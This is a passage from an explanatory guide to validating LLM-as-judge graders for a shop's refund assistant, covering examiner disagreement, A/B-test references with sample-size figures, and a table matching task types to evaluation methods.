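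One candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite the legal section that decided the case. The examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The three judges the researchers studied most closely gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three judges noticed the missing citation, but the grading rules did not specify how many points to deduct for it.

One examiner found the answer's reasoning unusable and two found it good. The three judges treated it as merely acceptable, with grades of about 6, which no examiner thought it deserved. Yet the examiners' grades average 5.3, so a team that used that average as ground truth would find all three judges accurate to within a point.

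Three of the 15 answers had this problem. On the other 12, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as the three judges did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. Over all 15, the examiners' alpha fell to 0.36, while the judges' was 0.77. Of the 26 models, 22 graded the disputed answers in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and none consistently graded them as the strict examiner did.

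Agreement among 26 judges is therefore poor evidence that a rule is clear. The usual way of selecting a judge makes this worse, because a judge that shared the strict examiner's reading would agree less with the panel, and the team would discard it. The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. The evidence comes from one strict examiner and three answers to one question, so we can't tell from it how common such splits are.

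If the shop's experts disagree in this way over an answer that omits the refund deadline, collecting more labels won't resolve it. Whoever is responsible for the refund policy has to decide whether an answer must mention the deadline and add that decision to the grading rules. The experts can then relabel the affected answers.

### User experiments as a reference

A team usually wants a better assistant in order to help its users or its business. It can test whether a new version does this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) recommends using judges to discard weak ideas before such a test, then running the judges on the test data. If users did no better with the version the judge preferred, the judge may be measuring something that does not matter to them.

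Spotify's results suggest that checks before launch miss a lot. Only about 12% of its A/B tests end with the company shipping an improvement. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary measures such as crash rates and how long people keep listening, and Spotify reports that no earlier evaluation had flagged those problems. These figures cover Spotify's experiments in general, not just changes that a judge had approved, and Spotify doesn't report how often its judges' preferences match the outcomes.

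Experiments need many users. If 20% of the shop's customers contact it again about the same refund, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%, it needs about 6,000 customers for each of the two assistants. At 500 requests a day, that takes 24 days. Checking a judge this way is even slower, because each experiment provides only one comparison. If the judge preferred the better version in eight of ten experiments with a clear result, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from 49% to 94%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

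User behaviour can also be the wrong standard. An assistant that approved every refund would probably please customers and reduce repeat contacts while losing the shop money. A short experiment also misses harm that appears months later. The shop should therefore require candidates to pass its payment checks before an experiment.

### Matching the reference to the task

The refund assistant needs several references, because changing the database, explaining the policy and dealing with an angry customer belong to different task families.

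| Task family | Most suitable reference | How to check the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculations, payments and other work with a defined result | Executed tests or a comparison with the correct final data | Have experts review a random sample of passing outputs |
| Code that other people will maintain | Tests, followed by review from the project's maintainers | Mix in human patches that the project has already accepted |
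| Compliance with a written policy | Expert labels based on a specific rule for each clause | Have two experts label the same cases and clarify the rule where they split |
| Tone, helpfulness and other matters of judgment | Several people, who may choose more than one label | Decide in advance how borderline cases count |
| Effect on users or sales | A randomised experiment | Set limits on costs and errors that users might not notice or mind |

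For the first row, if the shop reviews 60 random passing outputs and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of passes are wrong. It should review each candidate's passes separately, because the same tests can let through a larger share of mistakes from a weaker model.
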